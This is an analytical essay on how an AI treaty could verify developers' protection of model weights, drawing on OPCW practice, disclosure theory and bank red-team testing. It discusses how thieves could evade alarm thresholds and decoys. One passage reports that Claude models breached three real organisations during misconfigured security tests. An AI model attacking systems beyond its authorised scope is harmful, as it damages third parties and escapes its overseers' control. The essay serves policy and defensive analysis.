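Russia was a member of the OPCW and could read what the organisation sent to members, but its officers evidently wanted more. Membership therefore does not stop a state from spying on an organisation, and an AI inspectorate should expect the governments that fund it to be among its attackers.

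The OPCW also had to rely on a national intelligence service for its defence. An AI inspectorate would need similar protection wherever it put its headquarters, and the host country's service would be very well placed to spy on it. The Hague operation is public because it failed, so nobody can use it to estimate how often such operations succeed.

### Where to keep the records

The damage from a break-in at an inspectorate depends on what it has stored. Suppose ten AI developers each keep their own inspection records, and each has a 2% chance of having them stolen in any year. On average, thieves get 0.2 sets of records a year. If one headquarters holds all ten sets and also has a 2% chance of a break-in, the average is the same, but a single break-in exposes all ten developers. If thieves try harder because the headquarters holds more, and this raises the chance to 10%, the average rises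 to one set a year.

The OPCW reduces this danger by leaving some of the most sensitive material at the plants it inspects. In most inspections, site plans, photographs and diagrams of chemical processes can stay there for inspectors to consult during the visit. It also tries to store confidential information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from. It gives a government at least 30 days' notice before letting an employee see confidential information about that country, so the government has time to object.

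An AI inspectorate could go further and leave almost all its records at the developer's site. The inspectors could lock their notes and test results in a safe that opens only when both they and the developer's government are present, and take home only a short verdict. If a dispute arose later, they could return to check the original records.

The developer might tamper with or destroy the safe, so the inspectorate would want its own seals and perhaps a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal any changes. A fingerprint could not restore a destroyed file, so the treaty would have to treat missing records as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors treat a broken seal as a serious matter.

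### A technical body with two owners

The November 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues combines all three designs. It would create an international Coalition Technical Body, with divisions for work such as tracking chips. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would oversee it. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they would appoint its director-general.

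The two powers would also send their own people. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any medium-sized training run in the coalition. Both governments could place auditors inside organisations that seemed likely to do banned research. For a challenge inspection, both the inspected country and the country that requested it would have to accept the inspectors. The Council would also have to approve the inspection unanimously, so Washington or Beijing could veto one on its own territory, which no country can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

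The United States and China would then each run an independent verification effort, building on their intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced, including monitoring data and inspection results.

This right removes most of the protection that neutral inspectors could offer against the rival. Even if a technician from a third country examined an American data centre with perfect discretion, China would be entitled to the results, so it would not need to recruit the technician or break into the headquarters. Neutral staff could still make the inspection fairer and might keep secrets from other countries, but not from the government that the developer probably fears most.

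Under the draft's protections, challenge inspectors should pass on only information relevant to the agreement, and inspectors may not take data out of a training facility. Since the technical body cannot filter what it holds, secrets are safe only if they never reach it. Yet the body would hold a register of every large group of AI chips, with its location, serial numbers and network connections, updated at least every 90 days. It could also demand saved copies of models from the training runs it monitors, including the finished model. Read literally, the draft would entitle both powers to those copies. The models would be smaller than today's best, because the draft bans larger training runs, but their developers would be unlikely to see this as protection against theft.

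The rule could also discourage the tips the system depends on. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to trust the technical body with information about secret projects. If the CIA reported a hidden Chinese data centre, the body would have to give the report to Beijing, which could use it to look for the source. Whistleblowers would face a similar risk. The draft protects their names, but a detailed account of a secret project may identify one of the few people who knew about it.

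Other countries would fare worst. A French developer's data could go to the American and Chinese governments, but France, without a seat on the Council, would not have an equal right to see American or Chinese data.

Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on conclusions based on their own analysis, and the example of Iraq suggests they are right. But under an agreement on securing model weights, the powers would have to accept less than that. Each could help write the tests, watch neutral inspectors rehearse them on a dummy network, and receive the verdicts. If a power doubted a verdict, its experts could examine the relevant record at the developer's site under supervision. This would expose some information to the rival, but only when there was a dispute.

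Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed another way to limit foreigners' contact with developers. National regulators would supervise their own companies, and an International AI Agency would check that the regulators met a common standard. Countries whose regulators fell short could lose access to advanced chips. Foreign inspectors might then spend more time examining the regulator than the developer's security systems, although Belfield also expected trials of data centre inspections. This arrangement would reveal less about the developer's security, but a rival would have to trust a regulator that works for the government it suspects.

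### Who has the skills and no stake?

Finding neutral experts may be harder than designing a neutral body. Belfield wanted the agency to grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes. The members he listed were the United States, the EU's AI Office, Singapore and eight countries that have defence treaties with the United States: Britain, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany and Italy. China would have good reason to see their experts as friendly to the United States.

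The AI industry is just as concentrated. Starting from the published contributor lists of three American and three Chinese model projects, Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Many people on such lists come from other countries, but anyone who has worked for one of these companies has former colleagues at the company and may want to work there again.

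Most of the work does not require someone who can build a leading AI model. Banks, telephone companies and universities in countries such as India, Brazil and Switzerland employ people who can check access lists, examine a network or test whether guards search bags. A training programme like UNMOVIC's could turn such people into inspectors. The shortage is most serious at the highest security levels, where Belfield thought companies might themselves need help from their countries' intelligence agencies. Experts who know how intelligence agencies attack have often worked for one.

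Choosing inspectors from a neutral country would not guarantee safety either. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Many customers trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral, but the machines let the two agencies read the customers' messages.

Balancing inspectors' loyalties may be more realistic than looking for inspectors who have none. An inspectorate could assign three experts to each sensitive check, one from an American ally, one with ties to China and one from a country close to neither, and require all three to sign the result. This would make it harder for one government to distort the result, but it would also give each side a person who sees whatever the host shows the team. A balanced team is therefore best suited to judging tests whose results the host can safely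 reveal. For the few records that the host cannot safely show to such a team, a single inspector whom both sides accept, working on site and taking nothing away, would probably be safer.

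## Does showing defences to outsiders weaken them?

Inspectors will learn something about how an AI developer protects its models, whoever they work for. Whether that makes theft easier depends on how much the protection relies on secrecy. Knowing the thickness of a vault door helps a burglar little, but a safe hidden behind a painting is much less secure once the burglar knows where it is.

### What Kerckhoffs's principle means for an organisation

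In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that it causes no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should be secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later made this a working assumption, "The enemy knows the system being used", as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts.

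The evidence for the principle is good for ciphers. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of RSA, a method of encrypting messages on the internet. Its inventors published it, and by 2001 it had survived years of vigorous public attacks. Someone who knows exactly how RSA works still needs the key, and there are too many possible keys to try them all.

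Defenders can follow Kerckhoffs without publishing everything. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* accepts that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it operates. Relying on that secrecy is dangerous because owners may feel safer than they are and hear no criticism from outsiders.

An AI developer has many more secrets than a cipher, and it can't replace its building or staff as easily as a key. Mathematicians around the world have tested the leading ciphers, while very few outsiders have tested how one company combines its guards, software and staff. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good goal for a developer, but it doesn't guarantee that today's defences would still work after inspectors had seen them.

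### When secrecy helps a defender

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, argued that the value of hiding a defence depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time, and whether they tell one another. He used this to explain why soldiers hide their defences while many programmers publish theirs. If a homeowner digs a pit and covers it with leaves, the first intruder may fall in, but the next one will walk around it.

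The owner of a firewall, which filters the traffic entering a network, is in a worse position than the homeowner. A hacker in another country can test the firewall thousands of times with almost no effort and post the results online. Swire cited a figure of more than 10,000 attacks a month on American military computers. A hidden trap might stop the first ten attacks, but the owner needs a defence that still works after that.

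Surveillance is different because a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is. Swire therefore thought that defenders should usually keep their monitoring secret. Defenders can also protect other defences by changing them at random, so that what an intruder has already learned is no longer useful.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders:

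| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can already look up | Open source: software that many outsiders can examine and improve |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning about a flaw in software that many companies use |

Disclosure helps defenders most when many separate people use the same product and its maker cannot reach them all privately. A military commander needs it less, because the commander can tell soldiers about a flaw privately and order them to fix it. An AI developer is more like the commander, since it knows its own engineers and can give them orders. The main exception is a flaw in chips or software that other developers also use.

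How often a thief can try to get past a defence depends on where it is. Attackers can try a developer's public login page endlessly, as they can a firewall, but the systems around the weights are harder to reach. Dave Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected to Swire's model, arguing that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's computer and the attacker has no continuous access. A thief inside a developer's network is in roughly that position, and may have only one chance to move the weights before someone notices. Secrecy therefore protects the systems around the weights more than it protects the login page, and inspecting them would give away more.

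However, Aitel pointed out that people who would notice a stolen chair may not notice that someone has hacked them. An intruder who stays hidden for months can learn as much as an inspector.

Swire thought that a country at war should assume the enemy knows about any flaw the country has found in its own defences. He was less worried about ordinary hackers, who often followed written instructions and got stuck when one step failed. He based this partly on interviews with security experts and said that systematic research would be useful. Ordinary hackers are probably a greater concern now, because AI agents can try another approach when a step fails.

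### Which of a developer's defences need secrecy

A physical limit on outgoing data should still work after outsiders learn about it. Knowing that a link is slow does not help a thief get the weights out faster. Disclosure does harm if it also reveals a second link with no limit, though the main problem then is the missing limit.

A rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights should also keep working even if the developer publishes it, especially if software chooses the second person at random. Suppose 40 people have access and a thief has recruited two of them. When one requests a copy, there is only a one in 39 chance that the software chooses the other to approve it. The developer should still keep the 40 names secret.

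Encryption protects stored weights as long as the key stays secret. Confidential computing offers less certain protection. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) warned that the makers of confidential computing did not design it to withstand great powers, and thought it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China breaking it. Knowing exactly which product a developer uses could therefore help a rival state, even if it would not help a criminal.

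Alarm thresholds are much more sensitive because a thief who knows them can stay just below them. Randomness can help here as well. Suppose the developer picks a new limit each day between 10 and 100 gigabytes, with every value equally likely, and tells inspectors only the range. A thief who takes 50 gigabytes a day has a 44% chance of setting off the alarm on the first day and about a 95% chance within five days. To be sure of avoiding the alarm, the thief would have to take less than 10 gigabytes a day, so stealing a two-terabyte model would take more than 200 days. But low limits would cause more false alarms, and the developer's engineers might start ignoring them.

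Decoy files are the defence most like Swire's pit. If a developer hides the real weights among 19 convincing fakes and trying to open a fake sets off an alarm, a thief who has to guess has a 5% chance of picking the real file first, but one who knows which file is real can ignore the fakes. Inspectors could learn that decoys exist without learning which files they are, and the developer could make new ones after the visit.

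Methods for catching disloyal employees also depend on secrecy, and they are harder to replace. If a developer questions people who download files late at night, a foreign handler who knows this can tell a spy to download them during the day. The developer can change the rule, but it will eventually run out of good signs to look for.

Until the developer repairs it, an unpatched flaw is the most dangerous thing to reveal, because the only protection there is the thief's ignorance.

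The judgement about encryption rests on long experience, and hiding surveillance has some historical support. In 1917 British intelligence decoded the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. According to Swire, the British made the leak appear to come from the Mexican government so that they could keep reading German messages. The other judgements rest on reasoning about how the defences work, and they could be wrong for an AI developer that installs a good defence badly.

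### What developers already disclose

Developers already publish some of their security measures, mostly in general terms. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its weights and requiring two people to authorise access. Both measures should still work if attackers know about them. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI also calls for precautions such as multi-factor authentication and restrictions on sharing accounts, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. A thief learns very little from reading that a company follows such rules.

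The European Commission gained new powers to investigate AI developers at the beginning of August 2026, and by 26 August it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Among other things, the Commission asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they protect their physical infrastructure, and how much access they give outside evaluators.

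Reports disagree about how many companies had to answer the security questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relied on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that only selected developers received the security questions and that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the requests to more than 30 companies covered both security and copyright.

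Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. She did not say publicly whether the Chinese companies had to explain their defences against theft. If they did, the requests would be among the closest existing cases to a foreign government checking a developer's security. But a developer answering in writing can choose its words carefully and doesn't have to let an official into its data centre.

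Trust over AI security is limited even between allies. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with an American national security order, and the EU's tech chief, Virkkunen, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). That dispute was about using models, not inspecting their security, but an American government that worries about its allies' access to a model will also worry about showing a rival how to reach the weights.

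An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 goes further than the Commission's requests. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it protects model weights. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the public will get a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full report.

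Under the Illinois bill, the auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer can restrict taking notes, copying documents and removing them from the site, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that legislators added rules to protect proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

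In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI developers. Anthropic promised to admit them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would too. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that such an evaluator would have the same level of access as an employee while a model is in training. He said that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that China's rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a developer.

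The evaluators would test whether a model had become dangerous, but someone with an employee's access would inevitably learn a lot about the developer's security. A developer that accepts this must believe it can choose and supervise the right people. It can sue an auditor who leaks, and the police can arrest an evaluator who sells secrets, but neither threat means much to a rival state's inspector who has gone home. In his essay, Amodei also called for preventing the theft of weights to preserve America's lead over China, so his willingness to admit evaluators doesn't imply that he would admit Chinese officials.

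These arrangements could still help an AI treaty by giving developers practice at showing sensitive material under strict rules, but they also create new targets for theft. The offices that hold Illinois's full audit reports may be easier to break into than the developers. A rival that stole the reports would learn some of what its inspectors would have seen under a treaty, without having to open its own developers to inspection.

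### Disclosure can force repairs

The best reason to let outsiders inspect a developer's defences is that a flaw is dangerous whether or not anyone reports it. A developer may know about a weakness for years and leave it unfixed because repairs would slow research. An inspection gives the developer's managers a deadline for fixing it. If a leading state intelligence service was likely to find the weakness anyway, the people who learn the most from the inspection are those who can repair it.

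Secrecy can also protect managers from embarrassment. Swire argued that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about computer security than is good for society. AI developers have competitors, but customers can't easily tell which one guards its weights best, so competition puts little pressure on developers to improve their security. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguished the wish to keep attackers out from the wish to beat competitors. A developer that refuses to show something "for security reasons" may have either motive.

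Open-source software is only a partial comparison, though. The security expert Bruce Schneier has noted that publishing code makes it safer only if people study it and the developers fix mistakes promptly. A rival's inspectors would certainly study a developer's defences, but they might report most of the flaws they found, to look diligent, and save the rest for their own intelligence service.

### A map makes a good defence cheaper to attack

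The opposing argument is that showing defences to outsiders can help an attacker even if every defence is sound. Swire described an electricity grid that an attacker could bring down only by disabling, say, three of five control centres in a particular order. An attacker who didn't know how the centres depend on one another would have to find out during the real attack, but one with a detailed plan of the grid could build a copy and practise.

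The same could happen to an AI developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thief has to get past ten defences and has an 80% chance at each. The chance of getting past all ten is about 11%. If the thief can practise on a copy until the chance at each defence rises to 95%, the overall chance rises to about 60%. Knowing how the defences are laid out can therefore make theft much more likely, even if it doesn't reveal a serious flaw in any one of them.

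Germany's Enigma cipher machine shows how much knowing the design can matter. The Germans changed the key every day, yet Swire wrote that Allied codebreakers could make progress only after spies had learned enough about the machine. Kerckhoffs would fairly have said that Enigma was not good enough if it needed that secrecy. But the secrecy still gave the Germans time, which a developer whose defences are not yet good enough also needs.

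The case for inspection is probably stronger when a developer's security has many flaws. A capable rival can get in without inside knowledge of the defences, and the repairs would keep out criminals and other states too. The developers that gain most from inspection may therefore be the most embarrassed to allow it. If a developer has already fixed most of its flaws, an inspection would lead to fewer repairs, and knowledge of the defences might be the main thing a thief still lacks.

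### Repairs before reports

Security researchers often tell a product's owner about a flaw privately and publish it later, after the owner has had time to fix it. A treaty could copy this by having inspectors report flaws to the developer at once and to the other government only after, for example, 90 days.

Suppose neutral inspectors find ten serious flaws, two of which the rival would have discovered on its own. If the rival receives the report immediately, it learns of all ten before the developer has fixed any. If it receives the report 90 days later, after the developer has fixed eight, it learns of only two flaws it can still use. That is no more than it would have found without the inspection, and no other thief can use the eight fixed flaws either. The developer also knows which two remain and can watch them closely.

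The delay doesn't help if the rival's own officials find the flaws, since they can tell their government the same evening. In that case the developer has to make repairs before the visit. A domestic auditor or a hired team of attackers could look first, and the foreign inspectors could come after the developer has fixed what they found. Repairing real flaws to impress the inspectors serves part of the treaty's purpose, so giving the developer time to tidy up is less of a problem here than when inspectors are looking for hidden missiles.

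If the delay before reporting is too short, the report will describe flaws that can still be exploited, but a developer with unlimited time may never fix them. Design flaws take a long time to repair, so a fixed deadline for revealing their details would be reckless. After 90 days, the inspectors could instead tell the other government only that, say, two serious flaws remain. This would keep pressure on the developer to fix them, and a thief would learn that the flaws exist but not where they are.

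## Can a rival test an AI developer's defences by attacking them?

Inspectors can read an AI developer's rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights, but they can't tell from the rule whether the software enforces it. Companies usually answer such questions with a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union make important banks go through demanding tests of this kind. The attackers in those tests work for a company the bank has hired, whereas under an AI treaty they might work for a rival state.

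### From the contract to the retest

A system's owner and the testers first agree on the scope, which is the list of things the testers may attack. They also agree on rules of engagement, such as the dates, the forbidden actions and whom to call in an emergency. An AI developer might ask testers to steal a dummy file from the systems that hold its weights. It could put those systems and the staff who run them in scope, leave out its customers' accounts, and forbid the testers to delete anything.

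The testers then look for a way in and see how far they can get before somebody stops them. They report what worked and how to fix it. Once the developer has made the repairs, the testers can retest the same routes.

An ordinary penetration test often covers a single system. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), from the European Central Bank (ECB), sets out a broader version, the red-team test, in which testers imitate real criminals or state hackers and target the whole organisation, including its people.

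### What an attack can prove

A test shows what people and machines do on a normal working day. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) described financial firms where staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and helpdesks barely checked who was calling. An inspector reading written policies would be unlikely to discover either habit.

A successful attack is also easy to prove. If the developer puts a random code in the dummy file, testers who can repeat the code must have reached the file or had help from someone who did.

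A failed attack is much harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has a serious gap in its defences, and a good team would find such a gap 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a gap falls only to about 29%. A better team, or the same team with more time, might still get in, so the Bank of England asks testers to say what else they could have achieved.

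If the testers might be hiding a success, a reported failure is even weaker evidence that the defences are sound. If the team would conceal half of the gaps it found, the chance of a gap after a reported failure is about 41%. If it would conceal all of them, the developer learns nothing from the report and the chance stays at 50%.

### How regulators test banks

The British programme, CBEST, has run since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. A regulator asks a bank to take part and picks the services that matter most, such as payments. A small control group inside the bank proposes which systems to attack, and the two sides agree on what the testers should try to do. The bank then hires one company to work out who might attack it and how, and another to carry out the attack. Nobody else at the bank is supposed to know about the test, because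 defenders who expected it would be unusually alert. The process takes about nine to twelve months.

The EU's most important banks must go through a similar test at least every three years, as A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explained. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and follows the ECB's framework.

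| | CBEST | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the testers** | The bank, from companies that the Bank of England has accredited | The bank, but the authority can block its choice |
| **How long the attack phase lasts** | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active testing |
| **What the regulator sees** | Reports without staff names or technical details | Reports, without sensitive information if the authority's test managers ask for that |
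| **What the bank gets at the end** | A repair plan that the regulator follows up | A repair plan, and a certificate that the test followed the rules |

The EU rules let an authority block testers who don't meet requirements in national security law. So even among close allies, governments keep some control over who may attack a bank's systems to test them.

Both systems try to limit how much an attacker could learn by breaking into the regulator. British banks remove details such as system names and network addresses from their reports before handing them over. This protection has a gap, because the regulators' standard contract terms let them ask for every draft and all the supporting information. In the EU, the Commission strongly encourages authorities to have different officials oversee a test and supervise the bank while the test is under way. This keeps some of the findings from the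 bank's usual supervisors, although they still receive the repair plan.

### What the published results show

Before 2023, British regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters (2023), a law firm. They now publish a combined report. In 13 assessments in 2025, testers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per firm. The Bank of England didn't say how many attempts failed, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. Some of the 469 may have been small steps, such as collecting employees' names from public websites.

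The kinds of weakness are more informative than the number. Testers exploited unpatched computers, accounts with too much access, and monitoring that was slow to spot an intruder or missed data leaving the network. An AI developer would worry most about the monitoring failures.

The firms had also rated their own threat intelligence, or how well they find out who might attack them and how, and on average they scored above their targets. These scores could be accurate, since knowing about attackers is different from keeping them out, but a regulator who relied on them would have missed the passwords in the spreadsheets.

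Combining the results protects the firms, because a reader can't tell which of the 13 has the careless helpdesk. It would protect AI developers much less. If a treaty covered only two developers in each country, a thief who read that one of them had weak monitoring would have a 50% chance of guessing which one.

### What a rival would gain

A rival state's hackers answer to a government that may want the developer's model weights, and unlike a company that tests banks' defences, they don't depend on accreditation and reputation to stay in business.

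A successful test gives the rival a working route into the developer's systems. The developer can close the route if it hears about it, but the rival's hackers, like its inspectors, may not report everything. A dishonest rival would probably report the flaws that criminals and third countries could find and withhold any that only its own hackers could use, so even a long and useful report could omit the most important finding.

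The rival would also learn how quickly the developer notices an intruder. If the defenders cut the testers off after six hours, the rival knows that a real theft using the same methods has to take less than six hours. European bank tests reveal much more to the testers, because the defenders write a report that matches their own records to each step of the attack, and the two teams then replay the attack together. This is probably one of the most useful parts of the exercise for a bank, but it would show a rival which of its techniques to stop using. A developer could cancel the replay, but its own defenders would then learn less.

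Finally, the rival's hackers would get weeks of practice on the real target, with permission. In an ordinary spying operation, they would have to avoid detection the whole time.

In return, the developer would learn less than it might expect about the rival's abilities. A state's best hacking tools work largely because their targets don't know about them. Using one in front of the developer's monitoring systems could make it useless elsewhere, so the rival would probably bring its second-best tools. The rival could allow for what it had held back when judging the developer, but the developer might wrongly believe it had withstood one of the world's best hacking services.

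### Telling a test from an attack

When a bank's defenders spot an intruder during a test, the control group can ask the testers whether it was them. The testers log everything they do, and they have no reason to lie. But a rival's testers could claim that a real attempt to steal the weights was part of the exercise, or deny an action that went too far. A yearly test with 12 weeks of active attacks would give them this excuse for almost a quarter of the year. Hackers from other countries might take advantage of the confusion too.

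A rival could also keep using the excuse after the test ends. European testers have to remove any backdoors (hidden ways back into a system) they installed and delete the passwords they collected. A developer can check that the backdoors it knows about are gone, but it cannot search the rival's offices to check that the passwords were deleted. It would have to change every password the testers might have seen and perhaps rebuild some of the machines.

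One solution is to make the testers work from a room at the developer's site, using the developer's computers and a single connection. The defenders could then treat an intrusion from anywhere else as a real attack. But the developer could also record every keystroke, which would give the rival another reason not to use its best tools. The restrictions that make the test easier to distinguish from a real attack would also make it less realistic.

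Keeping the test secret from the defenders would create a different problem, because they might take it for a foreign intelligence operation and alert their government, which might retaliate. In European bank tests, the control team steps in before the response escalates. An AI treaty would need people in several government agencies who could do the same, and any of them might warn the developer.

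### When a test goes out of bounds

Testers can also break into the wrong system by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

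Anthropic was testing its own models and had nothing to gain from these break-ins. The European Commission's rules forbid testers to attack systems outside the agreed scope, but this offers little protection if someone sets up the test incorrectly. Rival states would probably want to use AI models in their tests, since real attackers use them. If a Chinese model testing an American developer strayed into a cloud company's network, Washington might have only hours to decide whether this was a fault or an attack, and Beijing would give the same explanation in either case.

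The developer could limit the danger by blocking the test computers' access to everything outside the scope and keeping a switch that disconnects them. It could also run the test on an isolated copy of its network, but a copy would leave out many of the bad habits and forgotten connections that testers are supposed to find. CBEST requires testers to attack a bank's live systems unless there are legal or ethical obstacles.

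### Who could attack instead?

A developer could avoid most of these problems by keeping the rival's hackers off its network. It could do this in at least four ways, but each gives the rival less reason to believe the result.

The developer's government could **hire its own testers and let the rival's officials observe**. The observers would see an attack take place but would struggle to tell a strong defence from a half-hearted attack. The host could also cheat. The Bank of England asks testers to report banks that leave weak systems out of the scope, warn their defenders, alter the final report or press for a good result, and a government could do all of these. The observers, in turn, might spy, so they would have to receive much less than observers of bank tests do. When a bank works in several EU countries, authorities that only observe its test receive a summary, the repair plan, the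 scope and the certificate, and the summary alone normally describes the routes the testers took and the weaknesses they found.

**A team from a third country** would have less reason to go easy on the developer. But the rival would have less confidence in the team's skill, because few other countries have hackers as good as the great powers'. The two governments could test that skill beforehand by hiding flaws in a practice network and counting how many the team finds, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Either government might recruit one of the testers, and the team's own government might keep a route into the developer's network for its own use. The EU requires outside teams to have at least three people, and the ECB (2025) wants testers to disclose who they are and what each will do. This disclosure would help both governments check the testers' backgrounds,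 but it would also show their intelligence services whom to try to recruit.

The rival could instead **choose the scenarios and leave the host to carry them out**. It might ask what would happen if an engineer with access to the backups tried to copy the weights over a weekend. CBEST similarly has one company draw up the scenarios and another carry out the attack. The rival would know that the test covered the threats it worries about, but not how hard the host's testers had tried. The host could also prepare for the scenarios in advance. To make this harder, the rival could submit 20 scenarios and the two sides could draw three by lot on the first day. The host would then have to prepare for all 20, which would improve its security.

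The rival could also use its scenarios to check what a spy had told it, as it could with tips to inspectors. But if it kept asking about one maintenance link, a careful host would notice and learn something about the rival's interests. Each side would therefore have a reason to keep its questions vague.

The last possibility is to **tell the rival only whether the developer passed**. This reveals the least, but the rival can't judge whether the test was difficult or how close the attackers came to succeeding. The ECB and the Bank of England don't grade their tests as pass or fail, because they want banks to learn from them. A grade would also give a government much more reason to rig the test, especially if failing meant it had broken a treaty. The testers could invent a result, and the rival would lack the details to challenge it.

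A pass would at least need a precise meaning, such as "the team did not obtain the code in the dummy file within 12 weeks". The EU's certificate for banks confirms only that the test followed the rules. Other authorities can rely on it because they follow the same rules and broadly trust one another. The ECB lets the official overseeing a test cancel recognition of the test if there are strong signs of foul play. In a treaty between rivals, both governments would want that power, and either could use it to throw out a result it disliked.

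These methods work better together. The rival could submit scenarios, the two sides could choose among them by lot, and a team from a third country could carry them out using the developer's computers. The team could give the details to the developer and only a verdict to the rival. The rival would then have some control over how hard the test was without learning how to break in. The testers would still know every route they had found, so the developer would have to repair the flaws quickly and hire a different team for the retest. The Bank of England already encourages banks to change testers between assessments, mainly to get a fresh approach. For an AI developer, changing teams would also help to show whether the first team had withheld any findings.

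## Can security be verified without revealing how it works?

Testers who break into an AI developer's network remember how they did it, even if the rival government hears only that they succeeded. A machine that did the checking and reported only the result would avoid this problem. Arms controllers have tried for decades to build such a machine to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it was made.

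### A box with two lights

A warhead gives off gamma rays, and a good detector can sort them by energy. The resulting pattern, or spectrum, shows which forms of plutonium or uranium are inside, and an expert may be able to work out something about the parts around them. The inspector only needs to know whether the object is what its owner claims, so an information barrier puts the detector and a small computer in a closed box, where nobody can see the spectrum. The computer compares the spectrum with agreed limits, then switches on a green light if the object passes or a red one if it fails.

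Britain and Norway began working on such a box together in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so the British had to keep their warhead designs secret from the Norwegians. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and the British played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the teams could practise without exposing any real secrets.

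The main difficulty was getting both sides to trust the box. The host has to be sure that it does not store or transmit the spectrum, and the inspector has to be sure that it does not show green for every object. Each side's precautions worry the other. Once the box has measured a real warhead, it may hold secret data, so the host will not let the inspector take it home and open it. If the inspector opens it beforehand, the host has to worry that the inspector put something inside.

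The two countries' approach was to design the box together and let the inspectors choose at random between identical copies, using one and taking another away to examine. Suppose the host makes ten copies and rigs some of them to show green every time. If the inspectors use one and dismantle one, the host's best plan is to rig five, which gives a 28% chance that the inspectors use a rigged box and dismantle a genuine one. If they dismantle all nine of the others, the host's best chance falls to 10%. These odds assume that the inspectors recognise a rigged box when they open it, which is not certain with a modern chip.

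The box also needs something to compare the warhead with. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method using a "golden copy", an object that both sides have already accepted as genuine. The measurements contain so much data that it is difficult to prove they hold no secrets, so the method scrambles them with a mask, a piece of material whose composition the inspectors don't know. If the golden copy and the warhead look alike behind the same mask, the inspectors learn that the two objects match but not what either contains.

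AI developers' networks differ more from one another than warheads of the same type do, so a golden copy of a secure developer is not realistic. Comparing servers within one developer is much easier, because it may have 1,000 that should all run the same software.

### Fixing a record before anyone asks for it

A digital fingerprint called a hash could help inspectors find stray copies of the weights, and it can also stop a developer from rewriting its records.

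Suppose a developer logs every time someone opens the weights, and the log reaches 50,000 lines in three months. The developer calculates a hash of each line, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing with the results until one short code is left. It gives that code to the inspectors. They can't reconstruct the log from it, but if the developer later changes a single line, the code will no longer match.

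The inspectors then pick 300 lines at random, and the developer shows them those lines with about 16 other hashes for each, which is enough to recalculate the code. The remaining 49,700 lines stay secret. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use the same structure in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* to check that an online AI service ran the model it claimed to run. They chose random checks because a full cryptographic proof can take hundreds of seconds for a single question to a model with billions of parameters.

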